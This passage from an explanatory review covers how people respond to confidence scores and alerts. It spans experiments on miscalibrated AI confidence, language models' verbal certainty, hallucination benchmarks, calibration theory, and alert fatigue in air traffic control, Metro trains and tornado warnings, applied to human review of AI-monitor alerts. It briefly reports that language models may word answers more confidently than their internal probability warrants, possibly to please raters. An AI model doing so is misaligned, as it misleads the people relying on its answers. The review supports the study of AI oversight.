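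Most people thought the AI's confidence was about right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. The three groups also rated their trust in the AI about equally. Without feedback, they had little to judge the AI by except how often it agreed with them.

Li and colleagues then ran the experiment again with 126 new people and told them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also learned the right answer after each practice photo and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their results hardly improved. With the overconfident AI, people changed an average of 1.7 right answers to wrong ones, down from 3.5 in the earlier experiment, but they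 also corrected fewer wrong answers, 4.1 instead of 5.6. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the earlier 7.2. With the underconfident AI the gain was 7.0 points, also not a significant change.

When people learned that an AI understated its confidence, their trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although they should have followed it more. When they learned that an AI was overconfident, their trust fell from 5.2 to 4.4. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a badly calibrated AI as they would a boastful or timid coworker, and so doubt its ability as well as its self-assessment.

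Participants may also not have known how large a correction to make. The message gave the direction of the error but not its size, and its example described a gap of 20 points when the real gap was 10. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the message from that of the feedback. Still, an operator who knows a monitor's numbers are wrong would probably do better to correct them than to display them with a caution.

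### Losing and regaining trust

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tracked how users' trust changed during a session by having people bet on a simulated question-answering system. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and its confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and staked between 0 and 10 cents on that decision. They then found out whether they had won or lost.

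On ordinary questions, the system was right 70% of the time. It showed confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. This made the confidence very informative, and a perfect player could have judged about 91% of answers correctly. The control group, which saw only ordinary questions, judged 89% correctly. The confidence was not strictly calibrated, because every ordinary answer marked 80% was right, when strict calibration would require 80% of them to be.

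Suppose the system gives an answer with 80% confidence, and a participant thinks it is 90% likely to be right. A stake of 7 cents has an expected gain of 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 7, or 5.6 cents. In general, the expected gain is the stake times (2q − 1), where q is the probability that the participant's decision is right. A participant maximising expected earnings would therefore stake all 10 cents whenever q was above 50%. Most people staked less, and Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of the stake as a measure of trust.

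After ten ordinary questions, the AI gave one group five wrong answers in a row, with confidence between 70% and 100%. A participant who staked 7 cents on one of these answers, marked 80%, lost 7 cents instead of winning 7. The remaining 45 questions were ordinary again, but this group staked only about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group. They judged only 78% of answers correctly and earned about 4.0 cents a question on these questions, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

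Other groups got between one and nine confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average stake up to question 40 | Average stake after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
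| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

The drop after a single error could easily have been chance. After five errors, people's stakes had not recovered by the end of the session, even though they had relearned how to read the system's confidence and were judging its answers almost as well as the control group. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, and the average session lasted less than seven minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the caution would last until the next day.

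Participants lost trust within five questions and did not regain it over the next 45, which could happen even if they were rational. In the first ten questions, a participant would see an average of 2.6 answers with at least 70% confidence, all of them right. Five confident errors bring the AI's record on confident answers to 2.6 right out of 7.6, or 34%. After that, only about one ordinary question in four adds a confident right answer, so the record takes about nine more questions to pass 50% and is only 74% by question 60. A person who kept count would therefore also be wary for a long time. Counting doesn't explain why participants bet less, though, because someone keeping count should have bet the full 10 cents once the odds were favourable.

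When the confident errors occurred only in maths questions or only in trivia, stakes fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and also by 0.53 cents on the other. If people treat a monitoring system in the same way, one badly calibrated detector could make them respond less to alerts from the other detectors.

Another group got five right answers in a row, marked with only 10% to 40% confidence. They also staked less afterwards, though the effect was smaller than that of confident errors, and they earned 4.2 cents a question. The two groups are not quite comparable, because confident errors made the system less accurate and unconfident successes made it more accurate. The second group trusted the system less even though the system's accuracy had risen and only the stated confidence was wrong.

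### Confidence in words

Language models often express certainty in words, and readers must judge how much confidence those words convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimate the chance that the answer was right. They compared these estimates with the probability that the model internally assigned to its answer. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have long since surpassed.

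The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers of the ordinary explanations did only a little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. This may explain some of the overestimate, but it doesn't easily explain why readers were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

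In a second experiment, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were sensibly more confident in answers that expressed more certainty. But they were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence.

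This matters for alerts that come with a written rationale. The drivers in Lees and Lee's study stayed responsive when they could see what had set off a warning, but they saw the cause directly, on the road. A rationale written by a language model may make an alert more convincing without making it easier for the reviewer to check.

Steyvers and colleagues next selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing responses, so it is weaker evidence than a new experiment. The matched wording also did not lead to better answers to the multiple-choice questions, which participants answered themselves after seeing the model's response. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a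 different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two untested explanations for why a model's words might not match its internal probabilities. Developers train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer detailed, confident answers. A model that has already produced an answer may also tend to continue with text that supports it.

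### How often current models guess

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often models do this. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not to half of all questions.

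After the test's October 2026 revision, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, got the most questions right, 68%, but guessed far more often. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right.

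Carbon had the highest net score, 54, although it answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1. That score and its hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right. But about 93% of Carbon's full answers were right, compared with about 76% of Fable 5.1's, so users had better reason to believe an answer from Carbon.

These rates concern factual recall, and a model that guesses at obscure facts may still be careful when it judges an agent's behaviour. They also don't measure whether the percentages a model attaches to its answers are accurate. But anyone using a language model as a monitor should test whether it reports doubt when a transcript is ambiguous.

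### Calibrated scores that people cannot use

Even calibrated scores may not produce good decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that people sometimes decided better with uncalibrated scores. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the 2022 work did not follow trust over time, so exaggerated scores might help at first and do damage later. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez explain that calibration may also not be enough because a score can be right on average and still conflict with what the person already knows.

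They consider a person who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's score. They call the person rational if, all else equal, a higher score or a stronger initial suspicion never makes the person less likely to act. They then prove that, in some situations, nobody who follows this rule can make the best decisions, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

In an invented example, a monitor raises 800 alerts, half marked 40% and half marked 60%. The reviewer has already skimmed the transcripts and found some of them worrying.

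| Alert marked | Reviewer's first impression | Alerts | True alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Not worrying | 300 | 70 | 23% |
| 40% | Worrying | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 60% | Not worrying | 300 | 220 | 73% |
| 60% | Worrying | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The monitor is perfectly calibrated, because 160 of the 400 alerts marked 40% are true, as are 240 of the 400 marked 60%. The reviewer's impression is useful too. Of the transcripts that look worrying to the reviewer, 55% are dangerous, compared with 48% of the others. But when the monitor's score is 60% and the transcript looks worrying, the alert is usually false. Perhaps lurid but harmless wording sets off both the monitor and the reviewer.

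If all mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to act on the alerts in the second and third rows and ignore the rest, which gives 620 correct decisions out of 800. That means acting on a 60% alert when the transcript looks fine and ignoring one when it looks worrying, which few people would think to do. A reviewer who follows the rule can make at most 560 correct decisions.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the four kinds of alert would then show 23%, 90%, 73% and 20%, and a reviewer who acted on everything above 50% would make all 620 correct decisions. Reviewers would have to record their impression before seeing the score, and the operator would need enough resolved cases at each level of confidence.

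The main question is whether people would learn such exceptions from experience. Someone who had seen the table would be sensible to break the rule, so "rational" has a narrow meaning here. But a reviewer without the table would need feedback on many alerts to discover the pattern, and few reviewers get that much feedback.

The 2023 paper also analysed existing data from 471 people who had judged paintings, sarcasm, city photos and incomes with an AI's help. They did better than the AI alone only on the city photos, where the AI's confidence was best aligned with their own. This fits the theory, but the four tasks differed in many other ways.

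*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) followed with a controlled test of 703 people. A computer picked a card from a pile of 65, and players guessed whether it was red or black after seeing 21 cards from the pile. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. To vary how well players' own confidence aligned with the AI's, the experimenters changed which 21 cards players saw. In the least aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the AI's probability suggested, the 21 cards tended to include too few red ones. Players therefore got misleading evidence in the cases where their own judgement could have improved on the AI's.

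When players' first guesses were poor, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often than those in the least aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. Some of this difference may come from the cards, which also gave some groups better information than others. A fourth group allows a fairer comparison because its cards were chosen in the same way as the least aligned group's, but their scores were adjusted by the proposed method. Its players chose the best guess only about two percentage points more often than the least aligned group, and the evidence for an improvement was weak when their first guess had been poor. So far, then, there is better evidence for the problem than for the proposed solution, although the adjustment removed less than half of the largest alignment error and a more precise one might do better.

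### What carries over to alerts

Participants in these experiments judged advice, and they usually lost a few cents or a point for a wrong decision. *Missing Pieces (2024)*, a field study of gig drivers using an AI decision aid, notes that earlier research on trust in such uncertain settings generally relied on hypothetical or low-stakes scenarios. With alerts, one kind of mistake can also do much more harm than the other. Li and colleagues' overconfident and underconfident AIs did about equal harm because every photo counted the same. Compared with the calibrated AI, the underconfident one led each person to miss about two more corrections, while the overconfident one led each person to lose about one more right answer. If missing a real danger is 50 times as bad as checking a harmless case, understating confidence is much worse than overstating it.

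The experiments also used AIs that were right at least half the time, whereas a monitor for rare dangers may be wrong in 99 alerts out of 100. If it is calibrated, most of its alerts will show low probabilities. Dhuliawala and colleagues' control group suggests people may be able to tolerate this. Three in ten of the answers they saw were wrong, always with fairly low confidence, and they still learned to bet more as the game went on. So a false alert marked 5% may damage trust less than one marked 90%. But nobody in these experiments had to check hundreds of 5% alerts in a row, and that workload alone might make people stop looking.

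Another difference is that the people who bet on answers learned the truth within seconds, while a reviewer who dismisses an alert may never find out whether it was true. That reviewer is closer to the participants in Li and colleagues' first experiment, who got no feedback and mostly failed to notice that the AI's confidence was wrong. Miscalibrated alerts could therefore mislead reviewers for a long time before they trust the monitor less.

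## Air and rail traffic control alerts

Traffic controllers have far more at stake than people judging quiz answers, because one mistake can kill hundreds of people. They work with the same alerts every day. They also watch the traffic themselves, so they can often compare an alert with what they already know. Accident investigators have described in detail how alerts fail in this work, but accidents are a biased sample of it, and studies of ordinary shifts are more reassuring.

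### The blocked warnings at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill while approaching Guam's airport at night. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had a minimum safe altitude warning system at Guam that could have warned a controller. This type of system compares an aircraft's current and predicted altitude with the lowest safe altitude for its position. If the aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the system alerts the controller with a sound and a message on the radar screen.

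The FAA installed the system in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. In 1993 it developed new software that blocked all warnings within 54 nautical miles. Guam's radar control centre had requested this as a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings, and the FAA's regional office approved it. After the software came into use in February 1995, the system covered only a ring one nautical mile wide and far from the airport, about 3.6% of the original area.

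In July 1995, FAA evaluators noted that the warnings were off but listed this for information only, so nobody had to act on it. A software update in April 1996 kept the restriction, and the evaluators who visited in April 1997 did not mention it. After the crash, the FAA could not give investigators specific reasons for the change.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, blamed the crash mainly on the flight crew but listed the blocked warnings as a contributing factor. According to the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the original system would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact. That would have been enough time for the radar controller to call the tower, the tower controller to radio the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill. A second radar system at Guam still had its warnings on, but its warning appeared only about six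 seconds before the crash and made no sound.

Controllers received no altitude warning in time, so this was not a case of ignoring one. The FAA had in effect set an extremely high warning threshold, which cut both the false alarm rate and the hit rate almost to zero. A temporary restriction like this can easily stay in place for years, because people complain about daily nuisance warnings, while a missing warning has no visible effect until an aircraft flies too low.

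The FAA adjusted the software to reduce false warnings and restored the alerts 17 days after the crash. Controllers then got about 18 nuisance warnings a day, which the agency kept working to reduce. A tolerable compromise had therefore been possible, and the FAA reached it quickly once it made the problem a priority.

The original system might not have saved the flight. The radar controller had stopped following the aircraft after handing it over to the tower, because of other duties. The NTSB thought a sound would probably have drawn the controller's attention back, but under the original settings the controller would also have been used to hearing false warnings. In the cockpit, the captain failed to react properly to an automatic callout that the aircraft had reached its minimum altitude, and to the first officer's call to abandon the landing.

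### Eight thousand alarms a week

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the crash to a faulty track circuit, a section of track that uses an electrical signal to detect trains. A stray signal made the circuit register as empty when a train was on it. The circuit had failed to detect almost every train for five days. When a train stopped entirely inside it, the automatic control system commanded the train behind to travel at 55 miles an hour.

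Software in the Metro's control centre flagged track circuits whose readings did not fit the pattern of trains around them. Each week it raised about 5,000 alarms for circuits that seemed to detect a train when none was there, and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed to miss one. That averages one alarm every 76 seconds, shared among three control desks. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms.

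Because these alarms were so common, the transit authority classed them as minor. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it, and the circuit's symbol on the screen could return to normal. Flickering circuits also created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week on the controllers' screens. To clear them, the software removed any train whose track signals had all disappeared for 30 seconds, and raised no alarm. This rule could also remove a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting.

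Track near Fort Totten set off multiple alarms in the five days before the collision. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected controllers to foresee the collision from these alarms. It was unclear what controllers should do about such an alarm, and the automatic deletion hid how serious the faults might be. The NTSB thought the number of alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. Their screens were also not designed to warn of an imminent collision.

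The desensitisation is an inference, since the investigators did not measure how controllers' responses changed as alarms accumulated. The other problems could explain the inaction on their own. Even a controller who gave every alarm full attention would have had no clear instructions, and the alarm would often have been gone a minute later. The investigators also thought that Metro managers gave these faults a low priority, which probably influenced how their staff responded.

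Many of the alarms probably came from real circuit malfunctions, but they were poor warnings because few of those faults could hide a train. When technicians tested 1,482 circuits later that year, they found 82 with the same kind of stray signal, and the transit authority judged that only eight of those needed correcting. This makes Fort Totten a better example of alarm fatigue than of the cry-wolf effect. It also shows why the NTSB proposed a new alert specifically for trains that disappear from the track data. The transit authority began developing one with a lower false alarm rate.

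### A test for the cry-wolf effect

Air traffic controllers also receive conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are on course to come closer than the rules allow. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested whether false alerts made controllers neglect true ones. It examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities that guide aircraft between airports.

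For each alert, the researchers recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the change took, and whether the two aircraft came too close. They counted an alert with no change of path as a non-response. If there were a cry-wolf effect, controllers at facilities with more false alerts should have left more true alerts unanswered or answered them more slowly.

Overall, 47% of the air traffic control alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with a larger share of false alerts were no less likely to respond to true alerts and no slower to do so, and aircraft there did not come too close to each other more often. The researchers attribute this to controllers watching the traffic and often acting before the alert.

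The journal version, Wickens, Rice and colleagues' *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), covers 495 alerts. Of these, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between facilities. Facilities with more false alerts had more non-responses, but there was no evidence that controllers were failing to respond to true alerts. Since a false alert needs no response, controllers with good judgement would also respond to fewer alerts where more of them were false.

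This is the best evidence in this field that professionals can tolerate many false alerts. The PPV was close to that in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, where false alarms slowed students' responses to true ones by more than a second. A delay that short would be hard to detect in radar data, though, because radar updates an aircraft's position only every several seconds and pilots need time to carry out an instruction. Longer delays should have been visible.

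A comparison of five facilities could also miss a moderate effect, especially since facilities differ in traffic and staff. Even at the facility with the most false alerts, about 42% of alerts were true, so controllers there had much better reason to look at an alert than someone whose monitor gives one true alert in a hundred.

### What controllers had already seen

An earlier FAA study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), examined the same question using voice recordings. Analysts listened to what controllers said to pilots and to each other in the five minutes before and after each alert. The two studies may share some data, since both covered five en route centres and Wickens commented on the FAA's analysis.

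| Type of alert | Alerts studied | Share with no response |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert, between airports | 231 | 62% |
| Conflict alert, near airports | 376 | 44% |
| Altitude warning, between airports | 46 | 91% |
| Altitude warning, near airports | 132 | 61% |

None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, the FAA's term for letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of conflict alerts were so brief that either the controller must have already dealt with the problem or it must have resolved itself.

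These figures imply that only about one conflict alert in six came before a controller's response. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% were nuisance alerts, meaning they were valid under the system's rules but gave the controller no useful information. This is much higher than the share of false alerts that Wickens and colleagues found, because a true alert also counts as a nuisance if the controller has already acted on the conflict.

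The FAA researchers chose busy periods with many alerts. In the en route recordings they requested, a conflict alert occurred about every three minutes. Controllers made no operational errors in the roughly 430 cases where they left an alert unanswered. This is reassuring, but such errors are rare, and if the alerts were independent, finding none would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about one in 140.

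The two research teams drew different conclusions from similar behaviour by controllers. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the alert system. Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because these alerts interrupt controllers and could make them less responsive to real dangers. The interruptions alone justify reducing nuisance alerts, even though neither study found that controllers had become less responsive.

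If most responses come before the alert, these studies mainly show that controllers are good at noticing conflicts. They are much weaker evidence of what people do when an alert is their only source of information.

Suppose every real conflict sets off an alert, but controllers would notice a share v of conflicts without it. If they respond to a share r of the alerts for the other conflicts, they deal with v + (1 − v)r of all conflicts. If v is two-thirds and false alarms halve r from 90% to 45%, controllers would still deal with 82% of conflicts, down from 97%. A reviewer who sees only the AI transcripts that a monitor flags can't notice problems in the others, so v is zero, and the same fall in r would cut the share of problems they deal with from 90% to 45%.

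Wickens and colleagues found a sign of this problem in their data. When the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to visualise, controllers relied on the alert system more but complied with it less. That is, they were more likely to wait for an alert before acting, but less likely to act when one came. They may have found it harder to tell whether the alert was right or what to do about it. The researchers suggest improving the system for these conflicts in particular, which makes sense because controllers need the most help with them.

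### When almost every alert is false

Controllers in West Africa worked with a much less accurate system. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from January to November 2023. These alerts are meant to be one of the last defences against a collision. Three experienced controllers checked the distances between the aircraft and found that only two alerts were valid, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6%.

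Most of the false alerts occurred because the system sometimes failed to match radar data with the positions that aircraft broadcast themselves. It then showed one aircraft as two and raised an alert because they appeared so close together. Only one aircraft was involved in 229 of the false alerts, and in another 29 the system had compared two positions where there was no aircraft. The other 55 involved two real aircraft that were far enough apart not to need an alert. Diack and colleagues attribute these partly to controllers who closed flight records just before the aircraft left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload.

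In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said they analysed a false alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they suppressed such alerts because there were so many. Nineteen said false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic situation.

Most controllers said they still checked the alerts, even though more than 99% of them were wrong. This is perhaps because the system raised only about one a day, and a controller could probably recognise one aircraft with two labels at a glance. In the laboratory experiments, too, people who could check an alarm easily usually did so. However, the controllers' answers are self-reported, and some may not have wanted to admit ignoring a safety alert.

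There were no incidents during the 11 months. Diack and colleagues think that controllers used other, more reliable alerts to anticipate conflicts. Only two of the 315 alerts were valid, so the lack of incidents isn't enough evidence that suppressing the alerts was safe.

### A true alert over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board (see the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*). Soper (2026) told the board in a presentation, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, that a conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. The controller should then have issued a safety alert telling the pilots where the other aircraft was and, if possible, how to avoid it. Soper thought this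 might have given them time to prevent the collision.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that the controller did tell the helicopter to "pass behind" the jet, and that the conflict alert was one of nearly half a dozen in the tower that evening. Wilson (2026) told the board that such alerts were common at the airport and that desensitisation was a concern. The alert also looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was.

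Other causes are at least as plausible. One controller was handling both helicopters and other local traffic, and their workload had risen about 90 seconds before the accident. The controller also expected the helicopter crew to see the jet and stay clear of it, because this arrangement had worked many times before. Soper found that the tower had a documented history of misunderstanding and misusing this arrangement.

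On ordinary shifts, a controller's own understanding of the traffic usually makes false alerts less harmful, because the controller can tell which alerts matter. But if that understanding is wrong, as in this case, it gives the controller a reason to discount a true alert. A controller who believes that two pilots can see each other would expect a conflict alert as they pass and might not find it alarming.

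Alerts can still work when controllers have missed a danger completely. In August 2023, a private jet came within 100 feet of a Southwest Airlines plane on a runway in San Diego, as The Answer Detroit reported in *Distracted controllers allowed planes to come dangerously close*. The controller and supervisor were attending to other things. An automated ground-tracking system alerted the controller, who had no mistaken explanation for the alert, and the jet pulled up in time.

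### Suppressing alerts more selectively

Controllers would receive fewer useless alerts if the system accounted for what they had already done. In *Signal Design Handbook*, a guide written for the FAA, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) point out that controllers cannot tell current US systems that they have noticed a danger and acted on it. If they could, the system could hold back the alert and continue to monitor the aircraft. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a similar "snooze" function in 2007, which would bring back a suppressed alert if the situation met further conditions.

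A controller who wrongly believed that a helicopter crew had a jet in sight might snooze a true alert. The system would then have to restore the alert early enough for the pilots to react. Even a short pause could be too long, since only 26 seconds passed between the first alert and the collision.

Another option is to make serious alerts stand out. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended alerts that become more obvious as a situation becomes more urgent, and Wilson told the NTSB that clearer signs of severity would help controllers respond faster. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin suggest also displaying the system's estimate of how likely the danger is. Graded alerts have had mixed results in laboratory experiments, which is a reason to test such a display on controllers before relying on it.

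Any of these would be safer than the restriction at Guam, which blocked warnings for every aircraft within 54 nautical miles, no matter how low it was flying, and had no end date.

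## Tornado warnings

Most people in a tornado's path depend on someone else to tell them it is coming, whereas an air traffic controller can usually see a conflict developing. US agencies have recorded tornado warnings, tornadoes and casualties for decades, so researchers can test whether people are more likely to die in places where a larger share of warnings are false.

### How the Weather Service issues and scores warnings

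The US National Weather Service's Storm Prediction Center issues a tornado watch for counties where tornadoes are possible. One of the service's 122 local offices issues a warning when forecasters think a tornado is imminent or has already formed. Forecasters base this decision on radar and data on the surrounding weather. *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) notes that these decisions vary greatly from one forecaster to another. Warnings covered whole counties until October 2007 and now cover a smaller area along the storm's likely track.

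The Weather Service tracks its false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false. This ratio is 1 minus the PPV. It differs from the false alarm rate F, since calculating F would require a count of all the harmless storms.

Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, found that the service met its goal of a false alarm ratio of 71% or less in 9 of the 12 years ending in 2022. It had missed its goal of a 72% hit rate since 2011. Yearly hit rates in *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a dataset from the service's parent agency, NOAA, include values from 57% to 64%.

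Forecasters issue about 2,900 warnings a year. With a false alarm ratio of 71%, about 840 of them would be true and 2,060 false. The country has about 1,400 tornadoes a year, so with a hit rate of 60% the service would miss the equivalent of 560. The hit rate is the average share of each tornado's time on the ground that was under a warning, so a tornado under a warning for half that time counts as half a hit.

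Some false alarms are close calls. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, explain that a warning counts as false if the tornado struck outside the stated area or time, or if nobody could confirm a tornado. But a warning counts as true even for the many people inside the area whom the tornado missed.

### False alarms and deaths

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used a regression model of casualties from 1986 to 2004 to test whether otherwise similar tornadoes killed more people in parts of the country where the false alarm ratio was higher. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect persisted when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

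Other differences between places could produce the same pattern. Strong tornadoes kill more people regardless of the local record of warnings, and places where tornadoes are hard to predict may have both more false alarms and less time to take shelter. According to Lim and colleagues, the model controlled for how strong and frequent tornadoes were and how far in advance warnings came.

Housing is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most US tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes, and false alarms are also very common there. If the controls did not fully capture how vulnerable people's homes were, the model's estimate of deaths due to false alarms would include some that were due to housing. The model also included no data on whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

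Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead time, the notice people get before a tornado arrives, affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes, or fewer warnings to avoid false alarms. By their account, reducing deaths would require forecasters to get better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones.

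### What residents believe and do

Surveys show more directly how people respond, but their results conflict. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that false alarms reduced trust in the Weather Service and made people less willing to act on future warnings. Missed tornadoes had the same effects, so a higher threshold for issuing warnings could lose as much trust as it gains.

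Lim and colleagues found almost no sign of a cry-wolf effect. In 2016 they surveyed about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states and compared their answers with each county's record of false alarms. People rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at an average of 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, but about 87% of the warnings in their counties over the previous five years had been false. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. The correlation between people's ratings and their county's record was about 0.01.

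Residents have little chance to learn how often warnings are false. Their counties averaged fewer than 13 warnings in five years, of which one or two would have been true. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants, by comparison, had 100 practice trials with feedback. Residents also define false alarms differently. Earlier surveys found that some people count it as a false alarm when a siren sounds but no tornado is in sight, or when a tornado misses their own property.

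People who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to say they had acted on a warning, such as by going to a safe place or collecting supplies. Each extra point on the scale of perceived frequency raised the odds by about 0.8%. The question's wording may explain this odd result. Respondents rated how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false, and people who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take shelter more often.

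The county's actual false alarm ratio had no significant effect on whether people said they had acted. Given the standard errors, a rise of one standard deviation in the ratio could plausibly have lowered the odds of acting by at most about 4% in one pair of surveys and 8% in the other. Even the larger drop would increase the number of people who failed to act by less than 10%, too little to explain 12% to 29% more deaths. But the surveys relied on people's memories and did not measure how quickly they acted.

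Lim and colleagues also review studies that found the opposite. Jauernic and van den Broeke reported in 2017 that Nebraska students who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. In a 2015 survey of 804 people, Trainor and colleagues found that people took less protective action where the actual false alarm ratio was higher, even though the actual ratio did not predict people's beliefs about it.

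Trainor's result could arise because false alarms change people's habits without changing the false alarm ratio they would estimate in a survey. Someone may stop going to the basement because the neighbours no longer do, and never form a view about how accurate warnings are. Alternatively, counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects sheltering. In either case, correcting people's beliefs about the false alarm ratio might do little to change their behaviour.

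In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 1,341 people said they did nothing because they had not thought the storm was a threat, while 459 said it was because they had not believed the alert was accurate. When a warning turned out to be false, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning.

### Fewer false alarms or a stated probability

A forecaster worried about the cry-wolf effect can issue fewer warnings or say how likely the danger is. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested both remedies in one experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. LeClerc (2014) describes the experiment in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

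The analysis included 354 of the 388 students who took part. Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to salt the roads on each of 60 simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money. Leaving the roads unsalted cost nothing if the temperature stayed above freezing and $5,000 if it did not, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Students could win a few real dollars if they finished with enough play money.

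Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, which was all the control group saw. The other eight groups also got advice from a computer aid on whether to salt, and four of them saw the probability of freezing as well. The aid advised salting when that probability reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Temperatures were freezing on 18 nights.

| Threshold | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost of following all the advice |
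|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

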